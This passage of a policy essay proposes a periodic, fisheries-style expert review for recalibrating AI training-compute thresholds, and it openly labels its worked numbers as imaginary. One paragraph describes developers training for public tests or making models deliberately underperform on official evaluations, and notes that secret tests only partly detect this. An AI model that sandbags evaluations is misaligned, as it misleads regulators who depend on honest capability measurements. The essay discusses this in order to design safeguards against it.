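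Existing laws have the same gap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and California's SB 1047 each gave a public body the job of revising the threshold. President Trump has since revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed the bill. The EU law remains in place, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it contains no formula for revising the threshold.

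The process described here extrapolates from fisheries practice. No regulator has proposed or tried it, and the numbers in its worked example are imaginary.

### What the panel should estimate

The terms of reference should ask reviewers to estimate how much training compute now produces the capability that the original threshold represented when the law took effect. Whether the legal threshold should follow that estimate is a policy question. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why the two can differ. Efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall to keep matching a given level of risk, because society may also get better at defending itself. These gains also let more developers reach a given capability, which can be a reason to raise the threshold.

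The terms also have to say which tests and scores represent the capability, which date the estimate is for, and which compute counts. EU law counts the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data, but this doesn't clearly settle whether the compute used to train the large model that generated the data counts too. None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined include the compute used to run a model after training. A panel couldn't change that, but it could report how much capability now comes from compute that the law doesn't count.

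Narrow terms of reference can also delay the review of important questions. The early review of the mackerel model covered the tagging data but not natural mortality, which wasn't addressed for another six years. The panel should therefore be free to list important questions outside its terms.

### Levels of review and what triggers them

Three levels of review would be enough:

| Level | What can change | Reviewers | Duration |
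|---|---|---|---|
| Update, every six months | Data only | The regulator's own statisticians | One month |
| Partial review, when needed | One component, such as the set of tests | Two outsiders | Three months |
| Full benchmark, every two years | Everything | Five outsiders | Nine months |

Nine months is short by ICES standards. But a regulator would have one model to review, while ICES has to spread its scientists over about 200 stocks.

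A review could also start early if new results differ from the model's forecast by more than a set factor. For example, the regulator could reopen the model if a developer reaches the reference capability with less than a quarter of the forecast compute, or if nobody can reach it with four times that amount. The trigger has to work in both directions, or it would favor high thresholds, just as governments' requests for reviews favor high catch limits.

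### Data and reviewers

Developers would report the training compute, the date training ended and the test scores for every model above a tenth of the threshold. Auditors would then compare a sample of the compute figures with other records. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill their customers, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests using those counts to calculate total operations. This would improve on current laws, which, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rely on developers' own figures without an independent technical check.

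The panel should decide which models to leave out before anyone calculates a rate of progress. Otherwise participants could see which exclusions move the threshold in the direction they prefer, as the people who chose the mackerel tags could.

Two separate teams would build competing models, following the West Coast rules for contested assessments. A contractor would select the reviewers, so that the regulator couldn't choose people who agreed with its staff. At least one reviewer should come from outside AI and be used to estimating quantities that nobody can observe directly. A survey statistician or an economist who measures productivity would qualify. Each reviewer should write a separate report and contribute to the joint summary.

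### Pass marks, grades and the fallback

The regulator should publish the pass marks before the teams show any results. There should be only a few, because the simulations by Kapur and colleagues found that most standard tests barely distinguish good models from bad ones. Four seem worth having:

- The computer search reaches the same solution from different starting points.
- In simulations of developers with different methods and budgets, the model recovers the true annual rate to within a factor of 1.5 on average.
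- In a hindcast of the past year, the model forecasts better than the rate from the previous review.
- Leaving out any one developer changes the annual rate by less than a factor of two.

A model that passed would get a grade, and the grade would determine the uncertainty buffer through the West Coast formula:

threshold = estimate × exp(σ·z)

The legislature would set z by choosing the acceptable risk that the threshold is too high, and the panel would set σ by choosing the grade.

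A reasonable grading system would depend on the data. Grade A would require training experiments at no less than a tenth of the threshold's scale. Smaller experiments would earn a B, and a model fitted only to published scores would get a C. If the estimate is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the thresholds are:

| Grade | σ after one year | Risk of 0.45 | Risk of 0.25 | Risk of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
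| B | 1.0 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

These values of σ are educated guesses. Ralston and colleagues got 0.36 for fish stocks, and the same calculation for the seven estimates of AI training efficiency in the previous section gives about 1.3. Precise terms of reference should reduce that spread, though nobody knows by how much. Without new data, a σ of 1.0 after one year becomes 2.0 after two.

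If the panel rejected the model, the threshold would follow a fallback schedule set in the law, for example halving every three months. That is a 16-fold fall per year, the same as Scher's median. A threshold of 10^25 would fall to 6.3 × 10^23 after one year, lower than a grade C model would give at a risk of 0.25. The schedule is strict so that a rejection doesn't loosen the limit the way one did for witch flounder. It also gives developers a reason to hand over data that would help a model pass.

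It doesn't cover every case. If a rejected model had pointed to a 60-fold fall, developers would gain from the rejection. The panel would then have to say whether any part of the result was still credible, and the regulator could choose the lower threshold.

### One recalibration from start to finish

Suppose a law has just taken effect that requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The legislature has accepted a risk of 0.25 and wants a new threshold in a year.

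In January, the regulator publishes the terms of reference and the pass marks. By the end of March, 14 developers have reported 60 models. The auditors find that one developer counted only the final pre-training run for a model, as published estimates usually do. The corrected compute figure is ten times higher, and the model is no longer the most efficient in the data.

The two teams then fit their models and reach the same disagreement as in the previous section. Both find that each year capability rose by 0.55 units and compute grew fivefold. One team puts k, the effect of compute, at 0.20 and finds that the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, while the other puts k at 0.12 and finds a 20-fold fall.

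The panel therefore needs evidence of another kind. It asks developers for confidential results from experiments in which they trained models of several sizes with the same recipe. Three developers agree. Their results put k at about 0.17, and the fall in compute is then

exp(0.55/0.17) / 5 ≈ 5-fold a year

The teams agree on a joint model with this value. It gives an estimate of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the following January.

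At a week-long workshop in July, the reviewers go through the tests. The simulations recover the true rate to within a factor of 1.4. The hindcast scores 0.7 against the older rate of progress, so the model's average error is 30 percent smaller than the error from using that older rate. Leaving out one developer at a time gives rates between 3.5-fold and 8-fold. The model passes but gets a B because the largest experiment used only 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is 2 × 10^24 × 0.51, or about 1 × 10^24 FLOP. One reviewer writes in her own report that the tests include too little hacking and recommends a partial review of that subject.

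In August, an analyst who has not seen the program writes a new one from the written method and gets a different result. The original program measured progress up to the models' release dates instead of the end of their training, and counted 14 months instead of 12. The error would have made the threshold 24 percent too low, and none of the four tests could have revealed it.

The regulator may adopt a figure below the panel's, but not above it, as with US catch limits. It adopts 1 × 10^24 in the autumn. In the United States, Congress could let an agency adopt the figure by interim final rule, with public comment after the rule is published. The regulator also publishes the method in a document like an ICES stock annex, along with the code and a list of the data it had to withhold.

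The next March, a developer reports reaching the reference capability with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The forecast for that month was 1.3 × 10^24, about nine times as much, so the threshold model is automatically reopened. The auditors start by checking whether the developer trained its AI model on the output of a larger one and left out the larger model's compute.

### The EU's scientific panel

Europe already has a body that could take on part of this work. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on the AI Act for two years. Their subjects include evaluation methods and how to classify models, which is the purpose of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. They can also issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, as *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. An alert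 could trigger the reopening of a threshold model.

The European panel is more like a fishery council's scientific committee than a review panel. It is a standing body with a broad remit, and it could choose a few members for each review or check outside reviewers' work. The main difference from the committee is that the panel only advises. Letting it set a ceiling on the threshold would probably require new legislation.

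Its membership rules also require at least 80 percent of the experts to come from the EU and its partner countries in EFTA and the European Economic Area, with one to three from each country. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, although many people who know how the largest models are trained work in the United States. But the rule probably also limits how many members have ties to American developers.

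### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to a confidential review of such a model took place at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2026. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change came from using AI in research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason.

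*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main analysis, which used an index that combines many tests. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. As with the West Coast fish stocks, the interval from a single statistical model understated the real uncertainty. The team wasn't unanimous, and said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

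METR saw information that no outsider could have collected, including test scores for unreleased models and the dates when employees began using them. But METR took part by invitation, Anthropic could decline its requests, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

Publication was the weakest part. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A fisheries reviewer under a CIE contract is in a stronger position, because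 the agency can't reject a report for what it reveals.

Even so, the review produced findings that Anthropic had not published. In August, the public version of a company document said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version said the factor plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

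METR (2026) has also given Anthropic a negative verdict, writing in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. So an invited reviewer with no legal powers can reject a developer's argument and publish the rejection. A less willing developer might not invite such a reviewer back, but a law requiring access would remove the need for an invitation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with employee-like access among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for legislation.

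### Developers hold the data

Fisheries scientists have their own research vessels, so they don't have to rely entirely on what fishing boats report. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing released models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had risen faster than a straight line from 2023 would predict, and that reasoning models had progressed about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted about as well, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. These tests are a kind of survey of capability, but they miss models that developers use internally and never release, and nobody runs an independent survey of compute.

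A legal duty to report compute, with audits and penalties, is the best available answer to misreporting. Records that developers don't control, such as those of chip purchases or electricity use, would also help. They might reveal a large hidden training run, much as market data exposed the unreported catches of southern bluefin tuna, but they wouldn't reveal that a reported compute figure is 30 percent too low.

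The regulator could also run its own small survey each year by training models at three or four sizes, both with the best published methods and with the methods of the year the law took effect. This would measure the efficiency gain directly and wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation. But it would miss methods that developers keep secret, and the results would have to hold at scales a thousand or more times larger.

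### The quantity can change faster than the review

If the compute needed for a capability falls 5-fold a year, a threshold that stays fixed during an 18-month review ends up 11 times too high. The threshold should therefore keep falling at the last accepted rate until the review ends. If the true rate rose from 5-fold to 10-fold a year just as the review began, a fixed threshold would end up 32 times too high, but one that kept falling 5-fold a year would be only 2.8 times too high.

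This works for moderate changes, but METR's result suggests that larger ones are possible. In the worked example, if the best models improve twice as fast while compute still grows fivefold a year and k stays at 0.17, all the extra progress must come from better algorithms and data. The compute needed then falls about 130-fold a year instead of about 5-fold. METR studied one company and mostly tasks with gradable answers, so it didn't show that this has happened across the industry. But a seemingly modest acceleration in capability could make an accepted rate useless within months.

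Early reopening helps only if the reviewers can finish before the next change, and at 130-fold a year they couldn't. Periodic review offers no good solution to this. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point anyway, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A panel should therefore be able to conclude that compute no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and that the regulator needs a different rule. Fisheries panels have no equivalent verdict, because the weight of the catch always affects the stock.

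### Few reviewers are free of ties

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but developers give it free access to their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. None of this is improper, but a regulator seeking a second opinion from people with comparable experience would have few to choose from.

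The academic field is small too. Five members of the EU panel belong or used to belong to the same Cambridge research center, according to the University of Cambridge.

Fisheries bodies have not solved this problem either. They rely on rotation and foreign reviewers. For compute threshold models, reviewers from other fields would probably help more, because much of the work is ordinary statistics. These reviewers would still need insiders to tell them whether a training recipe was typical, and a former employee who knows this may also own shares in the company. A regulator could hear such people as witnesses but keep them off the panel.

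### Developers can respond to the measure

Fish don't change their behavior to affect a stock assessment, although the people who catch them may. Developers can bias a compute threshold in either direction. They already have commercial reasons to train for well-known tests, and doing so lowers the threshold. Once the threshold depends on the scores, developers who want it higher will have an incentive to withhold their most efficient models or make them do badly on the official tests. These biases could partly cancel, but nobody could count on that.

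Secret tests that change regularly are a partial solution. If a model does much better on public tests than on secret ones, the developer has probably trained it for the public ones. A model that deliberately does badly is harder to detect, because the testers have no higher score to compare its results with. Access to the developer's internal results, such as METR had, would help.

Developers can also increase capability using compute that the law doesn't count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU threshold may miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative" training compute very broadly. Reviewers should therefore reconsider which compute counts at each full benchmark. Developers will have up to two years between benchmarks to use any gap they find.

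### How much to publish

ICES publishes its methods, and increasingly its code, because outsiders can't otherwise check them. With AI, publication can do harm, because a detailed account of why training became more efficient would help other developers make the same gains, and the threshold would go out of date sooner. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument for the redactions but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check.

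The panel could publish the equations, the code, the pass marks and the results of every test, and keep individual training recipes private. A second group of reviewers with full access could repeat the calculation and report only whether it got the same answer. The regulator, not the developer, should decide what to redact, and should release most of it after two or three years, when it would be less useful to competitors.

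This would be better than METR's arrangement, but members of the public would still have to trust people who had seen evidence they hadn't. Many fishers distrust assessments even when they can read them in full. A developer that lost an argument over a secret number could easily complain, and its competitors couldn't tell whether the complaint was justified.

### Mistakes that can't be reversed

An overfished stock can sometimes recover if managers cut the catch for long enough, so a fisheries review panel can accept an imperfect model. New data will arrive next year, and managers can then correct the limit. But if a compute threshold is too high, a developer may train and publish a dangerous model without any tests, and nobody can recall the copies.

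The regulator could respond by accepting a much smaller risk, but it would then have far more models to examine, most of them harmless. In the worked example, accepting a risk of 1 percent instead of 25 percent would lower the threshold from 1 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. By 2024, more than 200 models already exceeded 10^23 FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The real risk would also be higher than 1 percent if every team made the same mistake, because the formula covers only errors that σ measures.

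This is tolerable for a threshold that triggers tests, especially if regulators keep the tests for smaller models short. An international cap has no second stage, so the best option is probably to start low and raise the cap in small steps, each only after developers have shown that models at the current level are safe. That reverses the usual practice in fisheries, where boats keep fishing until an assessment shows a problem. Starting low would delay useful models, and it would still fail if better algorithms made training below the cap dangerous before the next review.
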